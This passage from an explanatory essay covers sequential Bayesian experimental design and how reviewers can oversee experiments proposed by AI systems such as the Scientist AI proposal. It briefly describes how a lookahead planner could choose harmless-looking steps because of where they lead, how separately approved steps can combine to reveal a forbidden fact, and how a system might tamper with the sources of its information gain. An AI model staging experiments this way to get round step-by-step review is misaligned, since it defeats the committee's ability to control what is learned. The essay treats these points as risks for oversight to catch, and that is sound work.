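# Reviewing experiments that an AI system chose for their value to later experiments

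## Choosing experiments one at a time or as a sequence

Experimental design is the branch of statistics that deals with choosing what to measure. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) traces the field from the farm trials of Ronald Fisher and his collaborators in the early twentieth century to current methods, which use a statistical model to simulate what a candidate experiment might show and score the experiment before anyone runs it. In sequential design, experiments are run in a series, and each result can inform the choice of the next experiment.

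AI systems have begun to choose experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls sequential design the natural form of experimentation for an "AI scientist". Such a system updates the probabilities of its hypotheses after each cycle and selects the next experiment by its expected benefit. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a research system that pursues no goals of its own and would favour experiments likely to tell competing theories apart.

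A person or committee that must approve each experiment has a fairly simple job when an experiment's value lies in its own result. The job is harder when the system proposes an experiment that should reveal little itself, on the ground that it will make later experiments more informative. Such a proposal can be correct, as a small example can show.

### Scoring a single experiment

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a sample contains a certain compound, and at the start yes and no are equally likely. These starting probabilities are the prior. After an experiment, Bayes' rule updates them by multiplying the probability of each answer by the probability of seeing the result if that answer were true, then rescaling the products so that they sum to one. The new probabilities are the posterior, and they serve as the prior for the next experiment.

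Entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, puts a number on how open the question still is. If yes has probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Even odds give 1 bit and certainty gives 0. In 1956 the statistician Lindley drew on Shannon's work to measure the information that an experiment provides, with an eye to cases where the aim is knowledge about the world and no decision hangs on it. The gain from a result is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. Nobody knows the result in advance, so the score averages over the possible results y, each weighted by its probability under the model. This average is the expected information gain of an experiment x:

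EIG(x) = H(prior) − Σ p(y | x) · H(posterior after y)

Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) note in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* that the quantity can also be read as how much knowing the answer would reduce uncertainty about the experiment's result. This gives a quick test, because an experiment scores zero whenever its results are equally likely whether the answer is yes or no.

The laboratory can choose among three experiments. The direct assay, D, is right 70% of the time. A positive result moves the probability of yes to 0.7 and a negative one moves it to 0.3, and the entropy is the same in both cases, so

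EIG(D) = 1 − (0.7 × 0.5146 + 0.3 × 1.7370) = 1 − 0.881 = 0.119 bits

The sensitive measurement, M, makes no errors, but the instrument has an even chance of inverting its signal, in which case a high reading means the compound is absent. A high reading therefore has probability one half whether or not the compound is present, so M alone gives 0 bits about the question. The calibration run, C, uses a reference sample to find out whether the instrument inverts. It doesn't involve the laboratory's own sample, so it also gives 0 bits about the question. Whether the instrument inverts is an enabling quantity, which is an unknown, separate from the question itself, that the laboratory must learn before it can use M to answer the question.

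All these scores depend on the model behind them (the 0.119 depends entirely on the 70%). Rainforth and colleagues consider this arguably unavoidable, since the scores concern data that nobody has gathered yet. Explicit scoring can still help. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), policies that computed expected information gain from a language model's stated probabilities gained roughly 2.5 times as much information as the best policy based on a frontier model. Ibis0, the paper's own model, did no better than the others when simply prompted to pick an experiment.

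### Adding up a series

The expected information from a whole series is the sum of the gains from its experiments, provided that one computes each gain from the beliefs that the earlier results have left behind. For two experiments,

total = EIG(first) + average, over the first result, of EIG(second | first result)

This is the chain rule, which Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021) prove in *Deep Adaptive Design* for a series of any length in which earlier results influence later choices. Shen and Huan (2021), in *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models*, prove an equivalent statement, that adding up the gain from each experiment gives the same expected total as comparing only the last posterior with the first prior.

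If the laboratory runs D twice, with independent errors, the two results agree with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The answer they agree on is then correct with probability 0.49 / 0.58 = 0.845, which leaves 0.623 bits of entropy. With probability 0.42 the results disagree, and the laboratory is back at even odds.

EIG(D, D) = 1 − (0.58 × 0.623 + 0.42 × 1) = 1 − 0.781 = 0.219 bits

The first run accounts for 0.119 of this and the second for the remaining 0.100. There is a 42% chance that the second run cancels the first, leaving the laboratory less certain than it was after the first run. If the laboratory had to guess, its best guess would be right 70% of the time after either one run or two.

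If the laboratory runs the calibration C and then M, C contributes 0 bits. The laboratory then knows whether the instrument inverts, so the reading from M settles the question and contributes 1 bit, for a total of 1 bit. Without the calibration, M scores 0 bits.

The sum is correct only if the laboratory updates its beliefs about every unknown in the model, as Rainforth and colleagues state. A planner that updated only its beliefs about the compound would discard the calibration, and M would still score zero.

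Computer scientists call this structure exclusive-or, because the reading from M depends on whether exactly one of the compound and the inversion is present. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) and *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) both use exclusive-or as a counterexample to the idea that information has diminishing returns, since either observation alone is worth 0 bits and the two together are worth 1 bit.

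### The greedy rule and the lookahead rule

An experimenter following a greedy rule, which statisticians also call myopic, runs the candidate with the highest expected information gain under current beliefs, updates those beliefs on the result and repeats the process. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk attribute the rule's popularity to its convenience, because it reuses the tools that already exist for single experiments and works even when nobody knows how many experiments there will be. It remains the usual practice, and *MD-BED* (2026) describes the decisions of conventional adaptive design as typically myopic.

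When the laboratory can run two experiments, the greedy rule selects D first, because D scores 0.119 bits and M and C each score 0. Whatever the result, D scores highest again, at 0.100 bits compared with 0 for M and C. The two runs of D yield an expected total of 0.219 bits.

Foster and colleagues illustrate the same failing with an example from outside the laboratory, in which two cuts must divide a line into pieces as even as possible. The greedy choice for the first cut is the middle, which leaves a quarter or three quarters as the best place for the second. The best plan cuts at one third and two thirds, so its first cut looks worse than the middle until the second is made.

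A lookahead rule picks an experiment for the total information expected from it and from those that follow. The standard way to write it is the Bellman recursion, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Let b stand for the current beliefs, about the inversion as well as the compound, and let n be the number of experiments left. The most information the laboratory can then expect is

V(b, n) = max over x of [ EIG(x | b) + Σ p(y | x, b) · V(b after y, n − 1) ], with V(b, 0) = 0

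The first term in the brackets is the gain from running x now. The second is the continuation value, the information expected from all later experiments after x, assuming each later choice is also the best available. *Adaptive Sensing beyond Non-Adaptive Information Limits* (Keshvari, Tuxbury and Lin, 2026) describes the solution as a backward construction. The best action at the last step is the one with the highest immediate reward, and at each earlier step it is the one with the largest sum of immediate reward and the continuation value already computed.

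For the laboratory, this calculation takes only a few lines. With one experiment left, the best choice after C is M, after M it is C, and after D it is another D. Adding the gain from each of these to the gain from the opening experiment gives the example's base table.

| First experiment | Gain now (bits) | Best second experiment | Expected gain from the second (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
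| D, direct assay | 0.119 | D | 0.100 | 0.219 |
| C, calibration | 0 | M | 1 | 1 |
| M, sensitive measurement | 0 | C | 1 | 1 |

C and M are equally good first experiments. A reading taken before the calibration can be interpreted afterwards, as long as the instrument behaves the same way both times.

*Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming* (Huan and Marzouk, 2016) shows that the greedy rule is this recursion without the continuation term. The two rules therefore agree when only one experiment remains. Whether C is a good experiment depends on how many are still to come. If the laboratory had the same beliefs but money for only one experiment, D would be the right choice and C would be a waste.

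The greedy rule loses much more in some problems than in others. Under a condition called adaptive submodularity, roughly that an observation never becomes more useful because of what came before it, a greedy policy achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best policy's expected reward. *Learning-To-Measure* (2025) explains that this guarantee no longer applies when observations are jointly informative, as when a chest X-ray is informative to a doctor only after an electrocardiogram. In the calibration example, the greedy rule gets 22%. *Greedy Adaptive Compression in Signal-Plus-Noise Models* (2012) constructs a two-stage measurement problem in which the greedy policy gains more at the first stage but can do arbitrarily worse over both stages combined.

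Sengupta (2026), in *Depth or Description?*, used simulations to measure the loss from planning too few steps ahead. In one family of tasks, a hidden context bit determines which of two blocks of features predicts the label. The right first question is to ask for the context, even though the answer alone reveals nothing about the label. Planners that looked ahead over the full series of questions scored 0.442 higher than planners that looked one step less far ahead, where a correct prediction earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and each question deducts a small amount. On a noisier family of context tasks, looking three questions ahead beat looking two ahead by only 0.037. Both families are designed to expose short-sighted rules, so the results are evidence that the loss can be large, but they are little guide to how often it would occur in a working laboratory.

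Looking ahead also takes a lot of computation. Sengupta estimates that an exact search needs roughly as many evaluations as the product of the number of candidates and the number of possible results, raised to the power of the search depth. With 20 candidate experiments and three possible results each, a greedy choice takes about 60 evaluations and a four-step search about 13 million. Many real problems have continuous settings and results, which makes an exact solution infeasible. *Information-theoretic receding-horizon active learning of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2026) gives the Bellman recursion, calls solving it exactly "generally impractical", and instead uses a fixed sequence of limited length that the planner recomputes after each observation. A continuation value in a real proposal will therefore usually be an estimate from a search of limited depth.

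A planner that looks ahead can still miss a plan like C then M if the plan is one step longer than the search. Sengupta proves that if no set of fewer than k answers changes the odds on the label, then every search from the start that is shorter than k steps values experimenting at exactly the value of stopping immediately. The term "one-step lookahead" can also mislead, because Huan and Marzouk use it for a method that is not greedy. Their method adds an estimate of all the value that comes after the first step.

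### Design policies

A lookahead calculation produces a plan rather than a fixed list of experiments, because the best next experiment may depend on the last result. In the calibration example, a list is enough because M follows C whatever C shows. A list is not enough in Sengupta's context tasks. With two features in each block, no noise and a penalty of 0.03 per question, the plan that asks for the context and then reads the indicated block has a value of 0.91, compared with 0.44 for the best fixed set of questions.

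A design policy captures this dependence as a function that takes the record of past experiments and returns the next one. Every rule described so far defines a policy, including the greedy rule. Rainforth and colleagues treat the greedy rule as an implicit policy, which one evaluates by updating beliefs and searching for the highest-scoring experiment each time. The best policy for the laboratory is to run C if the record is empty and M if it contains a calibration.

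For larger problems the function can be a neural network. Deep Adaptive Design, the method of Foster and colleagues, trains one in advance on simulated series of experiments to increase the total information gained, and the network then returns each design in milliseconds. Their motivating case is an adaptive survey, where a participant will not wait while a computer works out the next question. The network is fast because it skips the calculation that the other rules perform at every step, so it provides no table of gains with the experiment it chooses.

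Whichever of these methods produced the proposal, the reviewer of the laboratory's plan receives a request to run C, the calibration. If the reviewer recomputes C's expected information gain, they get 0 bits, compared with 0.119 bits for the assay that the laboratory could run instead. But C is the first step of a plan that yields more than four times as much information as the greedy plan. Tossing a coin would also score 0 bits, and C is more useful than a coin toss only because of a later experiment that the reviewer has not yet been asked to approve.

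## What a reviewer can check in a greedy choice

A proposal is legible for approval to the extent that it states the score the system used to choose the experiment, lists the rejected alternatives with their scores, lets a second party recompute the ranking from the same model, and will soon produce a result that bears on the forecast behind the score. A proposal can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a learned design policy may return an experiment with no score, although a result still follows soon. Legibility is separate from merit, since a proposal to toss a coin has a perfectly legible score of 0 bits.

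### Checking assay D

Suppose the laboratory's system follows the greedy rule and proposes D, the direct assay. To check this choice, the reviewer needs the question, the prior, the list of candidates and, for each candidate, the probability of each result under each answer. D has only two possible results, so the reviewer can recalculate its score by hand and get 0.119 bits. M and C both score 0, so D ranks first. The reviewer has then checked the stated score and the listed alternatives, and recomputed the ranking.

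The model reports the same gain, 0.119 bits, whichever way the assay turns out, so no result could contradict that figure. A single result can't test the 70% accuracy behind it either, because at even odds half of all runs come out positive whether the assay is right 70% of the time or 50%. A second run helps a little, since two runs should agree 58% of the time at the stated accuracy and 50% if the assay is no better than chance. The laboratory would learn more by running D on a reference sample whose contents it already knows.

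Suppose another test settles the question 11.9% of the time and otherwise comes back blank. Its expected gain is also 0.119 bits, but its actual gain is always 1 bit or 0, and a single blank is the likely result under the forecast. *Mean–Variance Risk-Aware Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (2026) scores designs on the spread of the gain as well as its average. With both figures, a reviewer has some idea beforehand of how much one result can show.

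The argument that greedy systems are easier to oversee assumes that their choices are legible. It also assumes that the laboratory can compute the score, that the score is right, that a high score justifies running the experiment, and that approving every step amounts to approving the series. If all of these assumptions held, a reviewer could oversee a whole research programme by recomputing the score at each step.

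### Computing the score

The reviewer could score D by summing over its possible results, and Rainforth and colleagues note that this works whenever an experiment has only a few possible results. An experiment that returns an image or a temperature curve has too many to list, so the laboratory must estimate the score by simulation. The standard method draws an answer from the prior, simulates a result, and compares the probability of that result under the drawn answer with its average probability under all answers. Estimating that average takes a new round of samples for each simulated result, and taking the logarithm of the noisy estimate introduces a bias. Because of these nested samples, halving the typical error takes about eight times the computation, compared with four times for an ordinary simulated average.

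Large gains are even harder to estimate. One estimator, introduced to experimental design in *A Unified Stochastic Gradient Approach to Designing Bayesian-Optimal Experiments* (2019), compares the true answer in each simulation with L others drawn from the prior. It divides the likelihood of the simulated data under the true answer by the average likelihood under all L + 1 answers. This ratio cannot exceed L + 1, so the estimate cannot exceed log₂(L + 1) bits. Reporting a gain of 10 bits therefore requires at least 1,023 other answers, and 30 bits requires about a billion. Blau and colleagues (2023) point out in *Statistically Efficient Bayesian Sequential Experiment Design via Reinforcement Learning with Cross-Entropy Estimators* that the estimators used to train design policies have the same problem, since the number of samples they need grows exponentially with the gain. McAllester and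 Stratos (2018) prove more generally, in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, that a lower bound that holds with high confidence and assumes nothing about the distribution can grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of samples.

However, a laboratory with an explicit model can use an estimator that makes assumptions. Blau and colleagues propose one that uses a flexible approximation to the posterior, though its estimates are only as good as that approximation. The limit also affects greedy scores less than lookahead scores. Gains add up over a series of experiments, so the total that a lookahead planner must estimate reaches the limit before the score of any single experiment does.

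The reviewer mainly needs the ranking, which can be right even when every score in it is wrong. Dinkel, Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models*, estimate the difference between two experiments by scoring both on the same random draws, so that much of the noise cancels. They then resample the differences to estimate the probability that one experiment beats the other, and drop the weaker candidates as evidence builds up. In a synthetic test with ten candidates, where the best scored only 5% above the runner-up, the method picked the best one in all 1,000 runs. Its estimates are biased upwards, but the bias grows with the true gain, which widens the gaps between candidates. An older estimator with the opposite bias picked the best one in 99.8% of runs. The method gives a reviewer with a finite list of candidates a practical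 way to recompute the choice, with a stated confidence in the result.

The reviewer can also use bounds on the gain. Doumbouya, Vidard and Zahm (2026), in *Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design*, derive lower and upper bounds that need no nested simulation. The bounds coincide when the model is linear with Gaussian uncertainty, and the gap between them grows as the model departs from that case. If the lower bound for the proposed experiment is above the upper bound for every alternative, the proposed experiment ranks first, even if nobody knows the exact scores. The reviewer needs to know what kind of number is on the form, because some approximations are biased. *Adjoint-Compatible Surrogates of the Expected Information Gain for Optimal Experimental Design* (2026) proves that one approximation that takes less compute systematically overestimates the gain, by an amount that depends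 on how much successive observations repeat one another.

Ranking candidates by noisy estimates tends to put those with favourable errors at the top. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, measured the resulting loss on a regression problem with a ten-dimensional design. An optimiser that climbed the estimated score ended 10.5% short of the best achievable value on average, while a policy that chose at random, with probabilities rising with the estimated score, ended 2.5% short. But a random choice is harder to review, because the reviewer can no longer confirm a proposal by checking that it ranked first.

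### Errors in the prior and the model

A reviewer who recomputes 0.119 bits from the laboratory's own model confirms only the arithmetic, not the model's inputs. If the assay is right only 55% of the time, a run is worth 0.007 bits. If earlier evidence should have put the probability of the compound at 95%, a run is worth 0.023 bits. Recomputing the figure would not reveal either error.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) point out in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* that a wrong model does harm twice, because the laboratory uses it both to choose the data and to interpret them. With the 55% assay, the laboratory would run a nearly useless experiment and then treat a positive result as grounds for 70% confidence. Abdulsamad and colleagues simulated a laboratory that expected Gaussian noise when the true noise had more extreme values. The reported gains were larger under the ordinary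 score than under a more cautious one, but the laboratory's posterior ranges for the unknowns contained the true values much less often than they should have. Their paper calls the larger figures "self-referential" because the laboratory uses the same model to claim the gain and to measure it.

The real result that comes in before each new choice can reveal that a greedy system's model is wrong, but the score may keep favouring experiments that cannot expose the error. Rainforth and colleagues give the example of a model that assumes a straight-line relationship. The most informative places to measure a straight line are the two ends of the range, whatever the prior, so the system never measures the middle and cannot detect a curve. In a simulated search for the sources of a signal, Tang and colleagues found that with a wrong model the prediction error of the standard greedy method rose slightly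 as experiments accumulated. Kulick, Lieck and Toussaint (2014), in *The Advantage of Cross Entropy over Entropy in Iterative Information Gathering*, describe a related failure, in which a system that greedily minimises expected entropy gets stuck for a time in a wrongly biased belief. They suggest choosing experiments by the cross entropy between the old belief and the new one, which favours experiments that could overturn the current belief.

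A reviewer can vary the assumptions behind a greedy choice and see whether the ranking changes. This is more useful than the best defence of the greedy rule, which is that a lookahead planner relies on the same prior and model for more steps before any real result arrives. That comparison seems right, but it gives the reviewer no reason to trust the score. D beats C at any accuracy other than 50%, so an error in the 70% figure matters little there. D's lead over M is more fragile, because M scores 0 only if the instrument is exactly as likely to invert its signal as not. If the chance of inversion is 30%, a reading from M is right 70% of the time and M ties with D. At 20%, M scores 0.278 bits and becomes the greedy choice. The reviewer should therefore ask how likely inversion is, even though that probability does not enter D's own score.

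Some scores allow in advance for errors in the model. The one from Abdulsamad and colleagues takes the worst case over all models within a set distance of the laboratory's own. Somebody has to choose that distance, and the choice can change the experiment completely. In a simulated comparison of two groups with 100 subjects, the ordinary score put 41 subjects in the first group, and sufficiently cautious settings put none there. At one of those settings, the average error of the estimates fell from 0.106 to 0.071, though some of the improvement may have come from the method giving each result less weight. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, report that their modified score does about as well as the standard one when the model is right and tends to do better when it is wrong. A simpler precaution is to use a model that expects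 noisier observations. Sloman and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, found that such models are less affected by this kind of bias.

In all three settings that Tang and colleagues simulated with a wrong model, the lowest prediction error came from a score that combined information with how well the chosen experiments represented the cases the laboratory wants to predict and how likely they were to offset the model's errors. A reviewer can get part of the benefit without a new score by reserving some experiments for places that are uninformative according to the model, such as the middle of that straight line.

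### Informative experiments that are dangerous

The formula for expected information gain doesn't account for harm. Giving volunteers a high dose of a new drug may be the quickest way to find out whether it is toxic, so the formula would rank that experiment first, even though an ethics committee would refuse it because a toxic dose would harm the volunteers. The result can also be dangerous if it shows how to make something harmful, but the score doesn't depend on who can read the result.

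Harm can be included in the score, since the framework lets an experimenter maximise any utility, not only information. But a large enough information gain could then outweigh any amount of harm, and the reviewer would also have to check the assumed weighting of harm against information. A separate limit on harm that applies however large the gain avoids this trade-off. The greedy rule makes that limit easier to apply, because the reviewer examines one definite experiment under present conditions, not a tree of possible later ones. The need for a hazard check is therefore no argument against greedy choice, but recomputing the ranking is not enough to approve an experiment.

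### Approving a series one step at a time

Suppose the compound in the sample is a marker of a donor's illness, and the committee has forbidden the laboratory to find out whether the donor is ill. The laboratory requests C, the calibration, to maintain its instrument. C gives 0 bits about the donor, and the committee approves it. Later the laboratory requests M for some other purpose. If the committee scores M against its initial beliefs, when inversion was an even chance, M also gives 0 bits about the donor, and the committee approves it too. The laboratory can then combine the two results to learn whether the donor is ill.

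The committee could have caught this by scoring M given everything the laboratory knew by then. After the calibration, M gives 1 bit of information about the forbidden question, which is enough to answer it completely. Reviewers can avoid the mistake by judging each step on the accumulated record, which a greedy system already uses to compute its own scores.

Some harms build up without any decisive step. If each experiment carries an independent 1% risk of a serious accident and the committee refuses only those above 2%, it will approve all twenty in a series, even though the chance of at least one accident is 18%. Scoring against the record does not help, because the twentieth experiment is no riskier than the first. The committee needs a limit for the whole series and a running total of risk to compare with it.

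Step-by-step approval of greedy choices has two advantages, although neither undoes the donor's loss of privacy, which is the same whether or not anyone planned it. First, a greedy score for the third experiment includes nothing about the ninth, so any combined harm is unplanned, whereas a lookahead rule could select harmless-looking steps because of where they lead. (A rule against training on consequences at LawZero, an organisation developing Scientist AI, is also meant to keep consequences out of what a system optimises.) Second, the reviewer can stop the experiments after any result.

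### The Scientist AI experiment generator

The Scientist AI proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* is a useful test case because it scores experiments one at a time and involves people in the process. The system maintains a probability distribution over theories that could explain the data so far. There are too many possible experiments to list, so a neural network called the experiment generator proposes them. The more information an experiment would give about the theories, the more likely the generator is to sample it. People then perform or simulate the chosen experiment and add the result to the data.

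Calculating the gain exactly for every candidate would take too much computation, so a second network estimates it. To make one training example for this network, the system samples a candidate experiment, a relevant theory, and an outcome that the theory would predict. It divides the outcome's probability under that theory by its average probability over the theories, and the network learns to predict the logarithm of this ratio. The average of this logarithm over many examples is the expected information gain. The developers then train the generator against the estimates, without simulating theories and outcomes afresh for each candidate.

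Of the four properties, the stated score remains available if the system attaches its estimate to the proposal. A network approximates the score, but someone else with access to the theories could check it for a named experiment by running the slower simulation and comparing the results.

A reviewer can get only a partial list of the rejected alternatives. The reviewer could have the generator draw a thousand experiments and print them with their scores, but the list would leave out experiments the generator rarely or never produces. If the generator had failed to learn about a good experiment, nothing in the list would show that it was missing.

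A reviewer can recompute the ranking of such a list, for instance with the paired comparisons of Dinkel and colleagues, but the ranking no longer determines the choice. Suppose the generator sampled from one experiment worth 1 bit and 99 worth 0.05 bits each, with probabilities exactly proportional to their gain. It would propose the best one only 17% of the time, so a reviewer who finds a better experiment than the one proposed has not found a mistake. To check the choice itself, they would have to check the sampling probabilities or replace the draw with a rule that takes the top of the printed list. The ranking would then determine the choice again, but the rule could pick the candidate whose gain was most overestimated.

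Of the checks on a greedy choice, the prompt result carries over best, because people run the proposed experiment next and add its outcome to the data. But as with assay D, a single outcome may not show that the true theory is missing from the system's theories. The estimator's training examples all come from those theories, so if the true one is missing, the estimator has learned to forecast gains only for cases where one of the others is true.

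Under the proposal, an experiment with a high score must still pass a safety check. A separate use of Scientist AI, called the guardrail, estimates the probability that an action would violate at least one plausible reading of a safety specification, and rejects the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. The paper applies the guardrail to the generator to avoid dangerous or unethical experiments, which provides the separate hazard limit that the greedy argument lacks. The paper also warns that a system designing experiments might tamper with the sources of its information gain, and proposes forbidding experiments that do so. But if the guardrail draws on the same theories as the estimator, a missing theory could make an experiment look both more informative and safer than it is. A reviewer would therefore want at least one judgement of harm from another source.

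The least settled question is how to review risks that accumulate across experiments. The paper proposes that Scientist AI keep no memory between queries, as a precaution against it forming goals of its own. A guardrail built this way could approve the calibration one day and the measurement the next with no record of the first approval. The paper does intend guardrails to assess long-term harm, and people could include the full record of past experiments in each query. The guardrail could then detect that M would now reveal the donor's illness. But the twenty small risks would each still pass a threshold set for single experiments, so the people running the laboratory would have to keep the running total themselves.

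## What a claim of future payoff asserts

The case for C, the calibration, depends partly on events that haven't happened, so the reviewer can't check it by recomputing a score. But the reviewer can split it into separate statements, most of which are easier to check than the whole.

### Shortfall, continuation value and plan

The immediate shortfall is how much less information the proposed experiment gives now than the best greedy choice would. For C it is 0.119 bits, because C gives no information now and D, the direct assay, would give 0.119 bits. The reviewer can check this figure the same way as any greedy score.

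The continuation value, the information expected from later experiments, is 1 bit after C. D has one too, 0.100 bits from a second run, and a proposal that leaves it out makes C look better than it is. *Scientific Promise* (2026) argues that whether an experiment is worth performing is a contrastive question, about which of many possible experiments to run. The proposed experiment beats the greedy choice if

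continuation value after the proposal − continuation value after the greedy choice > immediate shortfall

In the example, the left side is 1 − 0.100 = 0.900 bits. This exceeds the shortfall by 0.781 bits, which is the net advantage of calibrating first.

A continuation value needs a contingent plan that states which experiment would follow each possible result. The laboratory plans to run M whatever C shows, and C's result determines how to interpret M. In medicine, researchers often run a small pilot trial to find out whether a full trial is workable, and the pilot's result should determine what happens next. *Bayesian design and analysis of external pilot trials for complex interventions* (2019) describes a method for choosing between stopping, adjusting the trial and going straight ahead, based on which option has the lowest expected loss. If the full trial would follow in the same form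 whatever the pilot showed, and its analysis would ignore the pilot's data, the pilot has no continuation value.

Some later payoffs involve no enabling quantity. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013, originally from 1991) points out that a set of tests can be worth its cost even when no single test is. Suppose the laboratory cares only about guessing correctly. Its best guess is right 70% of the time after one run of D and no more often after two, so a second run looks worthless. After three runs, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. A proposal for the second run therefore has to include the third.

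It is hard to know how often payoffs like these arise. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study in which planning one test at a time did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a system for diagnosing congenital heart disease. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses the exclusive-or structure of C and M as an illustration but found no such pair of signals in the human-AI decision tasks it surveyed. This is weak evidence about laboratories, but it gives a reviewer some reason to ask how the payoff is supposed to come about.

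### The model and the horizon

The figure of 0.781 bits is based on an even chance that the instrument inverts its signal. If the chance is really 20%, the greedy rule runs M first, which gains 0.278 bits, and then C, which gains the remaining 0.722. The lookahead plan also gains 1 bit in total, so running C first has no net advantage. Starting with M is also safer, because the laboratory keeps 0.278 bits if the work stops early. Running C first beats the greedy rule only when the chance of inversion is between 30% and 70%.

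The advantage also depends on the horizon, the number of experiments the laboratory will run. With ten experiments instead of two, repeating D yields 0.678 bits, so C's lead shrinks to 0.322 bits. With no limit, repeating D would eventually settle the question too. *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) notes that most lookahead methods fix the horizon before data collection, although real campaigns often have uncertain budgets. A reviewer given a single figure for net advantage should ask which horizon it was calculated for.

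### Break-even values

Few reviewers could say whether 1 bit is the right continuation value, but they only need to know whether it is wrong by enough to reverse the choice. The break-even value of an assumption is the value at which the lookahead choice stops being better than the greedy one. British government appraisers call this a switching value, and Designing Buildings Wiki's *Switching value* quotes the definitions from earlier editions of the Treasury's appraisal guide.

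Suppose the campaign might halt after one experiment, and let q be the chance that it continues. Starting with C then yields q × 1 bits, and starting with D yields 0.119 + q × 0.100. The two are equal when

q = 0.119 / 0.900 = 0.132

Calibrating first therefore stays better unless the chance of a halt exceeds about 87%.

The calibration could also become outdated if the instrument starts or stops inverting between C and M without anyone noticing. If the chance of this is f, M gives 1 − H(f) bits. This falls to 0.219 bits, the total for two runs of D, when f is about 23%. The same limit applies to mistakes by M itself, so after a sound calibration M needs to be right only about 77% of the time to match two runs of D.

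The break-even chance of a reset depends a good deal on the exact wording of the assumption. If a power cut resets the instrument at random, the instrument is as likely to match the calibration afterwards as not. Only half of such resets spoil the reading, so the break-even chance is about 46%. If a warning light shows that a reset has happened, the laboratory can abandon M and run D instead, which raises the break-even chance to about 89%.

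| Assumption | Base case | C is no longer better when the chance is |
|---|---|---|
| The campaign halts after one experiment | 0% | above 87% |
| The instrument changes unnoticed before M | 0% | above 23% |
| A random reset happens unnoticed | 0% | above 46% |
| A random reset happens and a light shows it | 0% | above 89% |
| The instrument inverts its signal | 50% | outside 30% to 70% |

The technician who looks after the instrument can probably say whether it changes between a Monday calibration and a Tuesday reading more than 23% of the time. This doesn't require a precise probability or any knowledge of expected information gain. If the instrument has changed twice in two hundred sessions, the reviewer can stop worrying about that assumption. If it changes every few days, the laboratory should run M within the hour, or perhaps choose D.

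Each of these limits assumes that everything else goes to plan. Suppose the chance of a halt is 60% and the chance of an unnoticed change is 15%, both well within their limits. Starting with C then yields 0.4 × 0.390 = 0.156 bits, and starting with D yields 0.159, so the greedy choice is slightly better. When several assumptions are doubtful, the reviewer should ask for a calculation that varies them all together.

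The forecasts may also be biased. HM Treasury's appraisal guide, *The Green Book* (2026), requires officials to correct their estimates for optimism, preferably using the average error of their organisation's past forecasts. If the laboratory's earlier plans yielded half the information it predicted, the reviewer could cut M's 1 bit to 0.5, which is still more than 0.219.

Later experiments often fail to happen, and the rate of halting can exceed the 87% limit. Desai, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Pilot randomized controlled trials in the orthopaedic surgery literature*, found 49 pilot trials but only five corresponding full trials, one of them still under way, which is a halting rate of about 90%. They also cite a review in which eight of 45 pilots that announced further work led to a larger study. Mellor, Dutton and Hopewell (2023) surveyed researchers in *Determining external randomised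 pilot trial feasibility in preparation for a definitive trial*. Of those with completed pilots, 90% considered a full trial feasible, some only with changes, but 66% intended to run one. The most common obstacles were funding and the lead investigator's changed priorities.

These rates don't carry over directly to the calibration, because M may take an afternoon, while a surgical trial needs years of separate funding. Some pilots ended because they showed that a full trial would not work, or because the researchers thought the pilot had already answered the question. The better figure for the reviewer is how often this laboratory has run the later experiments that it used to justify earlier ones.

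### How one approval affects the next

The forecast depends partly on the reviewer's own later decision about whether to allow M. If they would refuse it, C is the worse choice, because the laboratory could follow C only with D, for a total of 0.119 bits, against 0.219 for running D twice. If the reviewer is unsure, running C first is still better unless the chance of refusal exceeds about 89%. This limit is slightly higher than the one for a halt, because the laboratory can still run D after a refusal.

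Approving C also means that a later refusal gives up more information. Refusing the whole plan at the outset gives up 1 − 0.219 = 0.781 bits. Once the laboratory has run C, it has one experiment left, and refusing M means settling for a single run of D. That gives up 1 − 0.119 = 0.881 bits, which is 0.100 bits more.

That small difference can reverse a decision. Suppose M uses up sample material that the committee values at 0.8 bits. At the outset, C and M together are worth 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 bits, less than the 0.219 from two runs of D, so the committee should refuse the plan. If it approves C anyway, reasoning that a calibration is harmless and that M can wait, it will later compare 0.2 bits for M with 0.119 for D and approve M. Each decision looks reasonable at the time, but the committee ends up approving a plan it would have refused as a whole.

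The usual warning about sunk costs doesn't help here. HM Treasury tells officials to ignore money already spent when they decide what to do next, and the committee already compares only the options still open. But C has removed the better alternative. The committee can avoid this problem by deciding about M, at least provisionally, before it approves C. If it expects to approve M, it should judge the two together. It could also reserve one extra experiment that the laboratory may use only if the committee refuses M. The laboratory could then still run D twice after C, and refusing M would still lose 0.781 bits.

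New evidence can still justify a change of mind. If C reveals that the instrument leaks, for example, the committee has a new reason to refuse M. A provisional decision should state which findings would overturn it, so that the committee can distinguish a new reason from pressure to continue because the work is half done.

### When other people use the results or run the next experiment

C and M together provide 1 bit only if whoever acts on the results uses both. A regulator who uses the raw reading from M without the calibration will be right half the time, compared with 70% of the time using a single run of D.

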